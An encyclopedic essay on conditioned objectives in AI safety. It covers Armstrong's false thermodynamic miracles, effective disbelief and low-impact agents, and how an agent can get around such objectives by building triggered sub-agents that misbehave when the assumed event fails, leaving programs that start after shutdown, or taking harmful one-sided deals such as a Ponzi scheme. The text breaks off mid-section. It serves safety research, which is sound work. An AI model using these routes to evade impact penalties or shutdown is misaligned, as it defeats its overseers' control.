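# How an agent can get around an objective conditioned on an event by building things that respond to the event

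## Objectives that count only if an event happens

A conditioned objective is a goal for an artificial agent that counts only in worlds where a chosen event happens. AI safety researchers have proposed such goals because an agent that pursues one will act as if the event were certain, even when it knows that the event will almost surely not happen. For example, an agent that acts as if its off switch were disconnected has little reason to fight anyone for the switch. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a flaw in this kind of design. The agent can build a tool, a program or a successor that checks whether the event has happened, does what the designers wanted if it has, and does something else if it has not. This triggered artifact can satisfy the objective completely, because the objective gives no weight to worlds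 where the event does not happen, even though the real world is usually one of them.

The letter A stands here for the assumed event, and not-A for the case in which it does not happen.

### Utility, expected value and the constant C

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring, so decision theorists average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given the action. This average is the action's expected utility, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the action for which it is highest.

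The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, and has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The zero point and scale of the utilities are conventional, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

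Now suppose the walker's objective is conditioned on A, the event that it stays dry, so that every rainy outcome has the same utility C, with or without the umbrella. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.6C + 0.4 × 5 = 0.6C + 2. Leaving it has expected utility 0.6C + 0.4 × 10 = 0.6C + 4. The walker therefore leaves the umbrella at home, whatever the value of C. The walker still believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent, but the possibility of rain no longer affects the choice.

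The general case has the same form. Write u for the ordinary utility function and E[u | A] for its expected value among the worlds where A happens. If utility is C whenever A fails, then

expected utility = P(not-A)·C + P(A)·E[u | A].

If nothing the agent does can change P(A), the first term is a fixed number and P(A) in the second term is a fixed positive multiplier. Neither affects the ranking of actions, so the agent picks the action with the highest E[u | A], as an agent certain of A would. The choice is the same for any value of C and any probability of A above zero, even one in a trillion.

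Tampering with the agent's beliefs directly is an alternative to conditioning its objective, but it works badly. *JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent whose starting beliefs rule out the assassination of President Kennedy. As evidence accumulates, the agent turns to miraculous explanations, finds no sign of other miracles, and probably concludes that a single, physically undetectable miracle caused the president's death. Its expectations about the future are then almost the same as anyone else's, so the false belief no longer has the effect its designers intended. Evidence can't undermine a conditioned objective in this way, because the agent can believe the truth from the start.

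### The false thermodynamic miracle

Armstrong gave the standard example in *False thermodynamic miracles*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He asked how designers could get an AI to act as if an event were nearly certain when they think it is nearly impossible. The AI is much smarter than the designers and knows everything they know, and it must also react sensibly when the event fails to happen.

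Armstrong's answer uses a wire that runs through a noisy gas. A signal sent down the wire almost always arrives intact. Very rarely, the gas molecules happen to move in a way that erases the signal and replaces it with a random one. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and it is the assumed event A. A dormant AI at the far end of the wire switches on only if it receives a particular 100-bit code, called ON, and erases itself if it receives anything else. The designers send ON. The agent whose behaviour they want to shape has a utility function that is constant in every world without a miracle.

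Let ε be the tiny probability of a miracle. A random string of 100 bits matches the ON code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, which leaves three kinds of world:

| What happens in the wire | Probability | Share of the worlds that count |
|---|---|---|
| No miracle, ON arrives | 1 − ε | none |
| Miracle, some other string arrives | ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | almost all |
| Miracle, and the random string happens to be ON | ε·2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

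The agent fully expects ON to arrive. But the code almost never gets through in the worlds that affect the agent's utility, so the agent plans for a future in which the dormant AI stays off.

The code then arrives, as expected, which rules out the middle row of the table. The only remaining worlds that count are those where a miracle replaced ON with an identical ON, and in those worlds the dormant AI is awake. The agent therefore drops its earlier plans and responds sensibly to the active AI. It acts as if the miracle happened while knowing that it did not, which explains the title. The agent also knew beforehand that it would almost certainly have to change course. It did not prepare because preparing helps only in worlds where ON arrives, and its utility is constant in nearly all of them.

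Armstrong thought designers could use this method to make an agent act on almost any assumption by changing what the wire connects to. In the post's comments, he suggested putting explosives inside an AI and having it value only worlds in which a certain wire in the detonator fails to carry its signal. Such an AI would have no self-protective reason to remove the explosives or keep people away from the button.

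Armstrong also proposed a version without gas, in which a powerful predictor computes how likely the agent thinks each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings is and sends the least likely one, choosing the first in order if there is a tie. Favouring any string makes the predictor less likely to send it, so the agent seems forced to spread its probability evenly, while outsiders know that the resulting tie will produce the all-zero string. Armstrong trusted the wire version more. A commenter pointed out that the predictor version fails if the agent gives any probability to the predictor departing from its rule.

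The wire has problems too. Somebody has to define a miracle and make sure that the agent can't cause one. The agent will also plan around how people would behave after a real miracle, which may be odd. Another commenter raised a problem that seems to me more basic. After strong evidence that no miracle took place, the few remaining worlds with a miracle may be mostly bizarre ones, such as worlds where a demon is deceiving the agent, so the agent could start to behave erratically. Armstrong agreed that this was a concern and thought it solvable.

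### Effective disbelief and events the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, formalized the idea as "effective disbelief". They start from the event that the agent should treat as impossible, which is not-A here. They compare two agents. One deletes every history in which not-A happens and rescales its remaining probabilities to add up to one. The other keeps accurate probabilities but receives a constant reward whenever not-A happens. They prove that if the agents cannot affect the probability of A, the same plans are best for both.

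They illustrate this with a coin. An agent convinced that a coin can only land tails would bet against heads at any odds. An agent that believes the coin is fair, but whose utility is constant whenever it lands heads, would accept the same bets. For example, it would accept a bet that wins one unit on tails and loses a million on heads. It would really lose the million if the coin landed heads, but its utility would be the same as if it hadn't bet.

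A commenter on *False thermodynamic miracles* described an extreme case, a device that slightly improves the agent's results if a miracle occurs, and explodes and destroys the Earth if none is detected. An agent with a conditioned objective would use the device, while someone who merely thought a miracle very likely might refuse because they could be wrong. The device is already a simple triggered artifact, since what it does depends on whether A happens, and the agent can benefit from it without needing to change the probability of A.

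The theorem does depend on that probability staying out of the agent's reach. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, from any point in the agent's history, its probability is the same under every policy, a policy being a full plan of what to do after each possible history. The agent may learn that an unriggable event has become more or less likely. It has no way of making it so. For a riggable event the formula above still holds, but P(A) now depends on what the agent does. It can be rearranged as

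expected utility = C + P(A)·(E[u | A] − C),

which brings out the new incentive. If the assumed worlds promise more than C, the agent gains by making A more likely; if they promise less, it gains by preventing A. The constant, which made no difference before, now decides which way the agent pushes. In the umbrella case, a walker who could control the weather would pay to keep the rain off if C were 0, and would pay for rain if C were 20.

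Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the incentive with a robot at a concert venue. The robot first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. Half the attendees are adults, and a person looks their true age group two-thirds of the time. At the door, the robot can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which loses it a point. Humans then check one attendee in a hundred at random, correct any wrong wristband, and deduct a point from the robot for the error. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

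The robot averages about 0.50 points per attendee if it judges people by their looks and 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband. It therefore gives everybody a wristband, including teenagers, and nearly everybody gets a drink. The reward at the bar depends on an event that the robot itself determined at the door.

Effective disbelief fixes the problem in this case. Let A be the event that a human checks the attendee, which depends on chance alone, and let the robot's rewards count only if A happens. If A happens, the robot loses a point for giving a minor a wristband, and the minor never reaches the bar with it. The best policy is now to give wristbands and drinks only to people the robot believes are adults. The robot does this with every attendee, even though it knows that 99 out of 100 won't be checked.

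How well such an objective works therefore depends heavily on the choice of event. Armstrong's earlier paper, *Utility indifference* (2010), recommends something like a quantum measurement rather than a coin toss or an event that is merely unknown to the agent. The probability of a quantum outcome stays constant and above zero. If an agent discovered that A was impossible, it would have to average utility over an empty set of worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. In the detonator example, "the wire fails by chance" is a good event to assume because the agent can do nothing about it. "The bomb does not go off" is a bad one because, as a commenter remarked to Armstrong, an agent that valued only those worlds would try hard to keep people from pressing the button.

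### Conditioning and intervention

There are two ways to suppose that A happens, and they can lead an agent to different actions. Conditioning on A means considering only the worlds where A is true, and so accounting for everything that A is evidence for. Intervening, written do(A), means supposing that something outside the system sets A, so A is not evidence about what came before it.

*Probabilistic Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) describes how a drop in air pressure causes both storms and a fall in a barometer's mercury, while the mercury itself has no effect on the weather. Suppose that pressure drops on one day in five, that the mercury falls on exactly those days, and that storms occur on 80 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of other days. If A is "the mercury falls", conditioning on A gives an 80 per cent chance of a storm. Under do(A), somebody has pushed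 the mercury down by hand, so the chance of a storm stays at its overall rate of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20 per cent. An agent whose objective conditions on A would board up the windows, but it might well not if its objective used do(A) instead.

A causal model is a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes this as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. The change then affects whatever the variable influences, but not the variable's causes.

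The two readings are nearly equivalent for Armstrong's wire. The random motion of gas molecules has no interesting causes, so learning that a miracle occurred reveals almost nothing else about the past. Designers can also use a rare random event to imitate an intervention on something that does have causes, such as a button that people may decide to press. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a die roll that, in rare cases, triggers a hidden mechanism that holds the button up or pushes it down regardless of any other force on it. An agent that values only those rare worlds will treat the button's state as unrelated to anyone's intention to press it.

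Both kinds of supposition can give bad results when the agent has already seen strong evidence against A. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* gives the example of a juror at a murder trial. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a street brawl, and the judge orders the jury to act as if he had not. If the juror sets "took part in the brawl" to false by intervention, the juror still has to explain the journalist's outburst and the judge's order, which are both consequences of the brawl. The best remaining explanation may be a conspiracy against the accused, which would suggest that he is innocent of the murder, an inference the judge did not intend. Conditioning has the same problem, and it also requires the juror to explain evidence about the causes of the brawl. If the accused has the tattoo of a gang whose members all took part, the juror may end up believing in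 a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. Armstrong's commenter was troubled by bizarre worlds of the same sort.

### What designers wanted from conditioned objectives

Much of the interest in these objectives began with the problem of shutting down an AI. Armstrong imagined a human holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. An indifferent AI, meaning one that gains nothing by changing the probability of an explosion, would have no motive to do this, and its designers could make it indifferent without understanding the rest of its goals. Later designs for shutdown buttons build on this idea. Another aim was to get honest predictions. A question-answering system scored only when nobody reads its answer has no reason to use the answer to steer its readers.

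Designers also hoped to limit how much an AI changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define a low-impact agent by the utility function

U = u − μR.

Here u is an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam or making paperclips, R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight. u has an upper limit and R has none, so that success at the task can't outweigh unlimited disruption.

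They measure impact by comparison with a world in which the AI was never turned on. Activation depends on a signal through a noisy wire, as in the thermodynamic example, so there is some small probability that the AI stays off, and the agent can condition on that event. One of their candidates for R describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the agent compares that combination's probability if the AI is on with its probability if the AI is off, and R is the largest difference. An AI that seized power would disturb a great many of these variables at once, while one that made a few extra paperclips should disturb hardly any.

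It is hard to get useful work out of such an agent. With a very large μ it does nothing. Its operators can lower μ step by step until it acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which it acts may already be dangerous. Some jobs also require a large effect on the world. They therefore proposed making the low-impact requirement conditional, so that the agent must have little impact only on the assumption that some event A happens, and can contribute to a large effect if A does not happen. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid, each on the assumption that the other is switched off.

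## The asteroid example and the robot that checks the condition

Armstrong proposed the laser design in April 2015 as a way to get a large benefit from agents built to avoid large effects. In his example, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and a laser could destroy it if someone supplied the right coordinates. A single low-impact agent won't supply them, because saving the planet would have a very large impact. Earlier designs got around this by exempting the agent's messages from the impact penalty. Armstrong felt that this was cheating, and the exemption also leaves nothing to stop the agent from putting something dangerous in a message.

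### How two low-impact AIs aim a laser

Armstrong's alternative gives the x-coordinate to one AI and the y-coordinate to another. Armstrong and Levinstein call them Alice and Bob. Each sends its answer through a channel that very occasionally scrambles it. For Alice, the assumed event A is that the channel scrambles Bob's answer. For Bob, it is that the channel scrambles Alice's. (From here on, A means Alice's version.)

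If A happens, the y-coordinate will be wrong and the laser will miss, so a correct x-coordinate will change very little. Alice's ordinary goal is to get the x-coordinate right, and sending it incurs almost no impact penalty, so Alice sends it. Bob sends the correct y-coordinate for the same reason, with the roles reversed. In reality, both correct coordinates almost certainly reach the laser, and it destroys the asteroid.

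Suppose, for illustration, that the laser can point at 1,000 positions along each axis, that only one combination hits, and that a scrambled or missing answer leaves the laser at a random position on the corresponding axis. If A happens, Alice's correct answer raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. If A doesn't happen, the same answer raises it from one in a thousand to certainty. Alice's penalty reflects only the small change, although the large one almost certainly occurs. If each channel scrambles one message in a thousand, both answers get through 99.8 per cent of the time.

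Most problems don't come in two halves like this, but a commenter showed how to split a yes-or-no question. Suppose people want the answer to a question Q. They pick an unrelated yes-or-no question H that has no practical importance, that AIs can answer and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI reports whether Q and H have the same answer, and the other reports the answer to H. Each assumes that the other's report is a coin flip. Either report alone tells people nothing about Q, but if the first AI reports "different" and the second reports "no", the answer to Q is yes.

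### Whether the second AI adds anything

One reader asked why anyone would tell Alice about Bob when they could just ask for the x-coordinate. The same reader pointed out that people might get the right y-coordinate some other way. This could spoil the design. If there were a 10 per cent chance that an astronomer would work out the y-coordinate by hand, Alice's answer would raise the chance of a hit by about ten percentage points even under A, and she might refuse to give it.

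Another commenter expected a clever AI to suspect a trick and send a wrong coordinate to be safe. But the design doesn't rely on fooling Alice, as Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* explains with some algebra. Take two actions, α and ω. Let g be the average gain in utility from choosing α over ω if A happens, and h the average gain if A doesn't happen. The overall gain from choosing α is

P(A)·g + P(not-A)·h.

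Designers who want the AI to act as if the odds of A were twice as high could give it a false belief that doubles P(A) relative to P(not-A). They could instead leave its beliefs alone and double every utility in the worlds where A happens, which doubles g. Both changes lead to the same choices if the AI can't affect the probability of A. A conditioned objective is the extreme case, in which h has no weight, so Alice can be almost sure that Bob's answer will get through and still choose as if it won't.

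The commenter accepted all of this but still objected that designers don't need the trick with two coordinates if they can make an AI act on any assumption they like, and that the AI will see through the trick if they can't. Armstrong replied that the aim was to get work out of an AI without having to define difficult concepts. "Deflect the meteor without undue impact" is hard to define, "reduced impact" seems easier, and making an AI act on a false assumption is easier still. Combining the last two might produce the desired result without anyone having to define it.

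Armstrong's reply doesn't quite explain why there have to be two AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein's version suggests a better answer. If a single AI sent both coordinates on the assumption that the channel scrambles its message, nobody would receive the original message in the worlds that count, so the impact penalty couldn't discourage the AI from sending a harmful one. With two AIs, Alice's message does reach the laser in the worlds that count. If Alice hid something dangerous in the x-coordinate, the damage would occur in those worlds too, and the penalty would apply to Alice. Splitting the coordinates between two AIs removes the penalty for one particular effect, which needs both coordinates, and keeps it for anything Alice could do alone.

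The split also has a drawback, which another commenter illustrated with a Ponzi scheme. In the worlds that count for Alice, the asteroid almost certainly hits. Alice could raise money for more computing hardware by defrauding people who won't want to withdraw anything before the impact. Under A, the asteroid arrives before the fraud has much effect. If the laser works, everyone survives and the scheme collapses later.

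Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt when Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, shared a write-up of this work. Kosoy argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a system that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct" x-coordinate might be one that affects the world through a mechanism nobody intended. A reader of the post replied that the asteroid is only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs can keep their impact low. That seems right, but Kosoy's point applies to other tasks too, because designers still have to say what counts as a correct answer.

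### The robot that checks

Armstrong pointed out the more serious flaw in the original proposal, which he called "subagent problems", and explained it in a follow-up. Instead of sending the coordinate directly, Alice can build a robot that sends the right coordinate if A happens and does something else if A doesn't. Alice's objective counts only the worlds where A happens, and in those the robot does just what the designers wanted. But in the real world Bob's answer almost certainly arrives, which means A doesn't happen and the robot does the other thing.

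The simple version, in which each AI only sends a number, works only as long as Alice and Bob can't see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein consider two robots that can move around, each acting on the assumption that the other is inactive while watching it work. Each robot would have to invent complicated explanations for what it saw, and its behaviour would probably become undefined. They therefore suggest that each AI might write the code for a sub-agent that goes out, deals with the other sub-agent and physically aims the laser. Armstrong's later post *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* develops this version. In it, each AI's assigned task is to design a robot's motivation, so the designers have to worry about what the robot will do when A is false.

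The flaw has a simple general form. Write (b₁, b₂) for an artifact that does b₁ if A happens and b₂ if it doesn't. If the artifact can't change the probability of A, the expected utility of building it is

constant + P(A)·E[u | A, b₁].

The second behaviour, b₂, does not appear in this formula. If b* is the best behaviour under A, the artifact (b*, b₂) is as good as any other, whether b₂ is sending the right coordinate or starting a war. With 1,000 possible behaviours, there are a million possible artifacts. If only one behaviour is best under A, 1,000 artifacts tie for best, and only one of them does b* in both cases.

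Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example of a concept that fits a low-impact requirement under A: nothing happens if A, and a nuclear war starts if not-A. The objective favours neither the war nor peace. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* describes this kind of failure as an absence of optimisation pressure rather than bad optimisation pressure, and adds that it could still be dangerous.

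The same problem arises without lasers or impact penalties. In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong imagines an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on 1 April (event A) and asks how to make it behave well if the president lives. One attempt lets the AI base its decisions on related facts, such as whether there is a nuclear war, but never on the president's death itself. This fails because the AI can decide, using only the permitted facts, to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and acts accordingly. The rule doesn't limit what the second AI may take into account.

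### Why the artifact can change course when its maker doesn't

Alice could also wait to see whether Bob's answer arrives and then do something else itself, but it has no reason to, because its later choices also count only under A. If the correct y-coordinate arrives, Alice behaves like the agent in Armstrong's wire example and chooses what is best in the worlds where the channel produced the right number by luck.

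That rule doesn't apply to the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent's choices with a policy and everything else with a transition function, which gives the chance of each next state of the world. A conditioned objective determines how the agent ranks policies. Once Alice has built the robot, its behaviour is part of the transition function, like the asteroid's movement. The robot can see the correct y-coordinate arrive, conclude that Bob's answer got through, and act on that conclusion.

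This difference depends on A remaining possible, as it does in Armstrong's false thermodynamic miracles. If Alice saw evidence that ruled A out completely, its choices would be as unconstrained as the robot's.

Some of the robot's mistakes matter to Alice. A robot that switches to b₂ whenever it sees the correct y-coordinate will also switch in the one in a thousand scrambled cases where the number is right by luck. A happens in those cases, so any harm the robot does there counts. The harm from b₂ is therefore left out of Alice's objective only to the extent that the robot avoids false alarms under A.

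An artifact can also keep having effects after its maker stops making choices. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a question-answering system whose objective is conditioned on its operators never seeing its answer. If they don't see it, an automated process checks the answer and rewards the system for accuracy. Otherwise, the operators immediately shut the system down with zero reward, then read the answer. The system has no more decisions to make by then, but its answer can still influence the people who read it.

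### What counts as a triggered artifact

A triggered artifact is something an agent makes or arranges that has a detector for A and behaves differently depending on whether the detector indicates A or not-A. Either behaviour can be doing nothing. The definition includes harmless artifacts, such as a device that sounds an alarm when A does not occur.

The detector doesn't have to observe A directly. *The president didn't die* notes that an AI forbidden to consider the president's death could rely on news reports of it instead. Even an ordinary thermostat can detect A indirectly. It measures temperature and turns the heating on or off, so it has all three parts, but in most buildings the temperature has nothing to do with the assumed event. If A is the event that Bob's computer is switched off, however, a thermostat that Alice installs in Bob's server room detects A, because a running computer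 warms the room. Whether a device is a triggered artifact therefore depends on which event its maker's objective assumes.

The agent does not need to build anything itself, because an agreement with someone else, such as an insurance contract, can supply all the parts. Suppose an agent's objective assumes that its house burns down, and an insurer offers a contract that pays £100 after a fire but transfers the house to the insurer if there is no fire by the end of the year. The agent will sign, because its objective counts only the case where there is a fire. This is another form of Armstrong and O'Rourke's bet on the coin, with an insurance assessor as the detector.

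A will does nothing until its maker dies, and the executor serves as its detector. It is a triggered artifact if the maker's objective assumes that the maker stays alive. Similarly, an AI whose objective assumes that nobody shuts it down could leave behind a program that stays idle while the AI is running and starts work when the AI stops.

An agent that rewrites itself is a harder case, because the artifact and its maker may seem to be the same thing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats such an agent as a physical system made of parts that can be changed. On that view, an agent that edits its own code is building an artifact out of itself. Whether the new version is a triggered artifact depends on its goal. If it keeps Alice's conditioned objective, it goes on acting as if A were true and is not a triggered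 artifact. A new version with an ordinary goal that counts in every world may well be one, even if its code never mentions A, because it will notice Bob's answer and respond to it.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the argument that a self-modifying AI committed to low impact should make sure its future copies are committed to it too. They don't find this fully reassuring even for an ordinary low-impact agent, partly because a programmer might define the penalty carelessly, for example as the output of a particular box that the AI could alter. The argument is weaker still for Alice, which has a reason to make its copies low-impact if A happens but no reason to care what they do if A doesn't happen.

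Alice could also leave instructions for a technician to enter the x-coordinate if Bob's channel fails and to cut the city's power if Bob's answer arrives. The technician would then both detect the event and act on it, so the arrangement fits the definition. Unlike a program, the technician can refuse to cut the power. If the technician would have gone home anyway when Bob's answer arrived, their behaviour would also depend on whether it arrived, but Alice didn't arrange that difference.

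The Ponzi scheme falls outside the definition because it has no detector, so a search for hidden triggers would not find it. It runs the same way in both cases until the asteroid either ends it or misses. It still exploits the same gap in the objective, because it does its harm in worlds that don't count toward the objective.

A commenter on *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* raised the opposite problem. Alice could build a robot whose only goal is to build a second robot, which checks for A. The first robot does the same thing whether or not A happens, so anyone applying the definition has to include whatever an artifact goes on to make.

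### Precommitments and pretended obedience

A precommitment is a step an agent takes now to limit its own later choices, or to make a threat or promise believable. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he cared what would happen when he heard the Sirens. A government that sets its missiles to launch automatically after an attack hopes the threat will prevent one. In both cases, the agent values the behaviour it has locked in, or the effect of other people knowing about it. Alice, however, puts no value on what its robot does if A fails. But if people learn about that behaviour before they know whether A has happened, they may react to it in worlds where A does happen, which are the ones Alice cares about. They might dismantle the robot, for example, and Alice would then have a reason to choose b₂ more carefully.

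Alice also differs from an agent that pretends to be obedient until it has a good chance to pursue its real goals, a change that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Alice hides nothing about its goals when it helps to aim the laser, because its objective favours the correct coordinate. Operators could test Alice for years, with Bob switched on or off, and never see it turn against them. The change would come in the robot, which needs no hidden goals because a relay with two settings would be enough to switch its behaviour.

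## When the agent has a reason to build a triggered artifact

Alice can build a robot that misbehaves whenever Bob's answer gets through, but being able to build it isn't a reason to. The argument that a conditioned objective leads to harmful triggered artifacts has four premises:

1. The objective gives no weight to some of the things that can happen when A fails.
2. The agent can build something that detects A, or a reliable sign of A.
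3. The artifact can do things that the agent would not do itself.
4. Nothing else in the objective favours harmless behaviour when A fails.

If all four are true, the agent is free to build the harmful version, but whether it gains by doing so depends on which outcomes the objective leaves out. A small calculation shows how much difference that makes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Alice's objective has the low-impact form u − μR, with μ = 1, and A has probability 0.01, which Alice can't change. A careful robot gets u = 0.6 and has negligible impact, so R = 0. An expansive robot, which takes over whatever resources would help with the task, gets u = 1 with R = 10. A switching robot is careful if A happens and expansive if it doesn't.

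| Robot | Goal and penalty always count | Goal and penalty count only if A happens | Goal always counts, penalty only if A happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expansive | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Switching | −8.904 | 0.6 | 0.996 |

In the column where everything always counts, the penalty works as intended. The switching robot is expansive 99 per cent of the time, so its average penalty is 9.9 and it does almost as badly as the expansive robot.

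If the goal and the penalty both count only when A happens, Alice's objective is fully conditioned. The switching robot is careful in every world where A happens, so it and the careful robot both score 0.6 on average across those worlds. Alice has no reason to prefer either one, and even a slight disadvantage would decide between them. For example, if fitting a detector reduces u by 0.001, the switching robot scores 0.599 and Alice prefers the plain careful robot.

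The result is quite different if the goal always counts and only the penalty depends on A. The switching robot now earns the higher u in 99 worlds out of 100 and never incurs a penalty. Its advantage over the careful robot is

P(not-A) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396.

Alice would build it even if the detector took a third of a unit to build. Choosing a rarer event for A makes the problem slightly worse, since the advantage would be only 0.2 if A had a probability of one half.

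The two objectives also lead to different behaviour when A does not occur. If the whole objective is conditioned on A, the robot could do anything, including careful work. If only the penalty is conditioned on A, the robot will do whatever maximises u regardless of impact, which is the behaviour that designers add the penalty to prevent.

The last column assumes that Alice calculates the penalty as if A were certain and subtracts all of it. This fits the framework of Armstrong and Levinstein, who stress that R is a penalty the AI calculates from its own probabilities, not a utility function. If the penalty were an ordinary loss of utility in the worlds where A happens, Alice would multiply it by 0.01. The expansive robot would then score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and beat the careful one without needing a detector. Designers could put the careful robot ahead of the expansive one again by raising μ above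 4, but the switching robot would still score 0.996 however high they set μ.

### Deals that pay only if A happens

Even a fully conditioned objective can give Alice a positive reason to cause harm, because Alice can do more than choose between robots. Suppose Alice can make a deal that adds 0.1 to its score if A happens and causes a loss of L if A doesn't. An agent that cared about both possibilities would value the deal at 0.01 × 0.1 − 0.99 × L, and would refuse it unless L were below about 0.001. Alice counts only the case where A happens, so its score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and it accepts the deal however large L is, like the agent that bets on a coin at any odds.

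The Ponzi scheme in the asteroid example is a deal of this kind. Alice gets its computing hardware before the asteroid is due and owes the savers their money only afterwards, so the repayment date serves as a detector. The commenter who thought of the scheme had Alice choose people who would otherwise have just saved the money. This choice helps Alice because its impact penalty still covers the days before the asteroid arrives, and these people will behave much the same until then.

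The scheme depends on the debts almost never coming due in worlds where A happens. Suppose the hardware adds 0.1 to u, the collapse has R = 10, and Alice averages the penalty over those worlds. The scheme is then worthwhile only if the Earth survives in fewer than one in a hundred of them. If a correct x-coordinate alone gives the laser a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hit, the average penalty is 0.01 and Alice goes ahead. But in the later version of the example, in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, the asteroid might miss the Earth on its own. If it had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the average penalty would be about 0.5, and Alice would leave people's savings alone.

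Economists have a theory of trades like these. An Arrow security pays one unit in one state of the world and nothing in any other. *Time-state Claims*, an introduction to the subject, describes an apple tree that will produce 63 apples next year if the weather is good and 48 if it is bad. One dealer buys and sells promises of a good-weather apple for 0.285 apples today, and another buys and sells promises of a bad-weather apple for 0.665. Three bad-weather apples can therefore be exchanged for seven good-weather apples, since each set is worth 1.995 apples today. An owner who cared only about what happens in good weather would exchange all 48 bad-weather apples for 112 more good-weather apples, and would then have 175 apples if the weather was good and none if it was bad.

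That owner would also want to go further and promise bad-weather apples that the tree will never produce. *Markets for state-contingent claims*, a set of lecture notes, remarks that traders in these markets may disagree about probabilities but must all give every state a probability above zero, and asks students why. An equation elsewhere in the notes suggests the answer. For an investor with the best possible plan, every state satisfies

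π·U′(c) / u′(c₀) = q.

Here π is the state's probability, U′(c) is the value of a little more consumption in that state, u′(c₀) is the value of a little more consumption today, and q is today's price for one unit in that state. If the investor thinks π is zero, the left side is zero but the price isn't, so the equation has no solution and the investor keeps selling as long as anyone will buy. The same happens if the investor knows the true π but doesn't care about consumption in that state, which makes U′(c) zero. This is the market form of Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem on effective disbelief.

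Alice would run into limits, as real investors do. In the apple economy, a rating agency inspects the grower's property and checks how many promises the grower has already made. Alice's u can't go above 1, so all its deals together can add at most 0.4 to its score under A, although nothing limits the losses when A fails. Alice also has to find someone to trade with, or a process like the Ponzi scheme that turns later harm into an earlier gain. The lecture notes describe their markets as unrealistic, partly because covering every state would take a huge number of securities. But Alice only needs to distinguish A from not-A, and the terms are generous. A trader who gives A a 1 per cent chance breaks even by promising Alice 99 units if A happens in return for one unit if it doesn't. The apple grower would be the one to go hungry, whereas much of the loss from Alice's deals could fall on other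 people.

### Which outcomes the asteroid designs leave out

Every version of the asteroid design has an objective that leaves something out, but the versions leave out different things. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, Alice is "indifferent or nearly indifferent" to how the world turns out if Bob is on. Her wish to send a correct x-coordinate and the low-impact requirement both apply on the assumption that Bob is off. Because this objective is fully conditioned, a switching robot scores only as well as a careful one, while deals like the Ponzi scheme are attractive.

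In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, each AI always wants its coordinate to come out right, but has to keep its impact low only if the other AI is off. Under this objective, the switching robot wins. One commenter on the post pointed out that the AI would like to create a sub-agent that does high-impact things to get the right coordinate if, and only if, the other AI is on. Armstrong replied that the design's restrictions on the robot's goals would make such "if and only if" instructions impossible, but he didn't dispute that the AI would want to give them. His first explanation of the flaw, in 2015, also seems to concern this kind of objective, because it treats doing the task and having a low impact under A as two separate components of the AI's utility.

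The word "nearly" in Armstrong and Levinstein's description could also cause trouble. Suppose Alice gives u a thousandth of its usual weight when A doesn't happen, and gives the penalty no weight then. Because not-A is 99 times as likely as A in the worked example, u under not-A still carries about a tenth as much weight in her decision as u under A. The switching robot gains 99 × 0.001 × 0.4, or about 0.04, on the scale where the careful robot scored 0.6, which would justify building a detector that took few resources.

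Designers can avoid the premise by scoring every world. Armstrong and O'Rourke define a compound reward, which gives the agent one reward function if one unriggable event happens and a different one if another does. If the events are A and not-A, every outcome gets a score, including whatever a robot does when A fails. The designers then have to decide what the agent should want in that case. For the asteroid, the obvious choice is the ordinary low-impact objective, which brings back the original problem that Alice won't help to save the planet.

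### How good the detector has to be

Some events are easy to detect. The president's death in *The president didn't die* is very public, and an AI could infer it from news reports or from a combination of other events that would almost never occur together otherwise.

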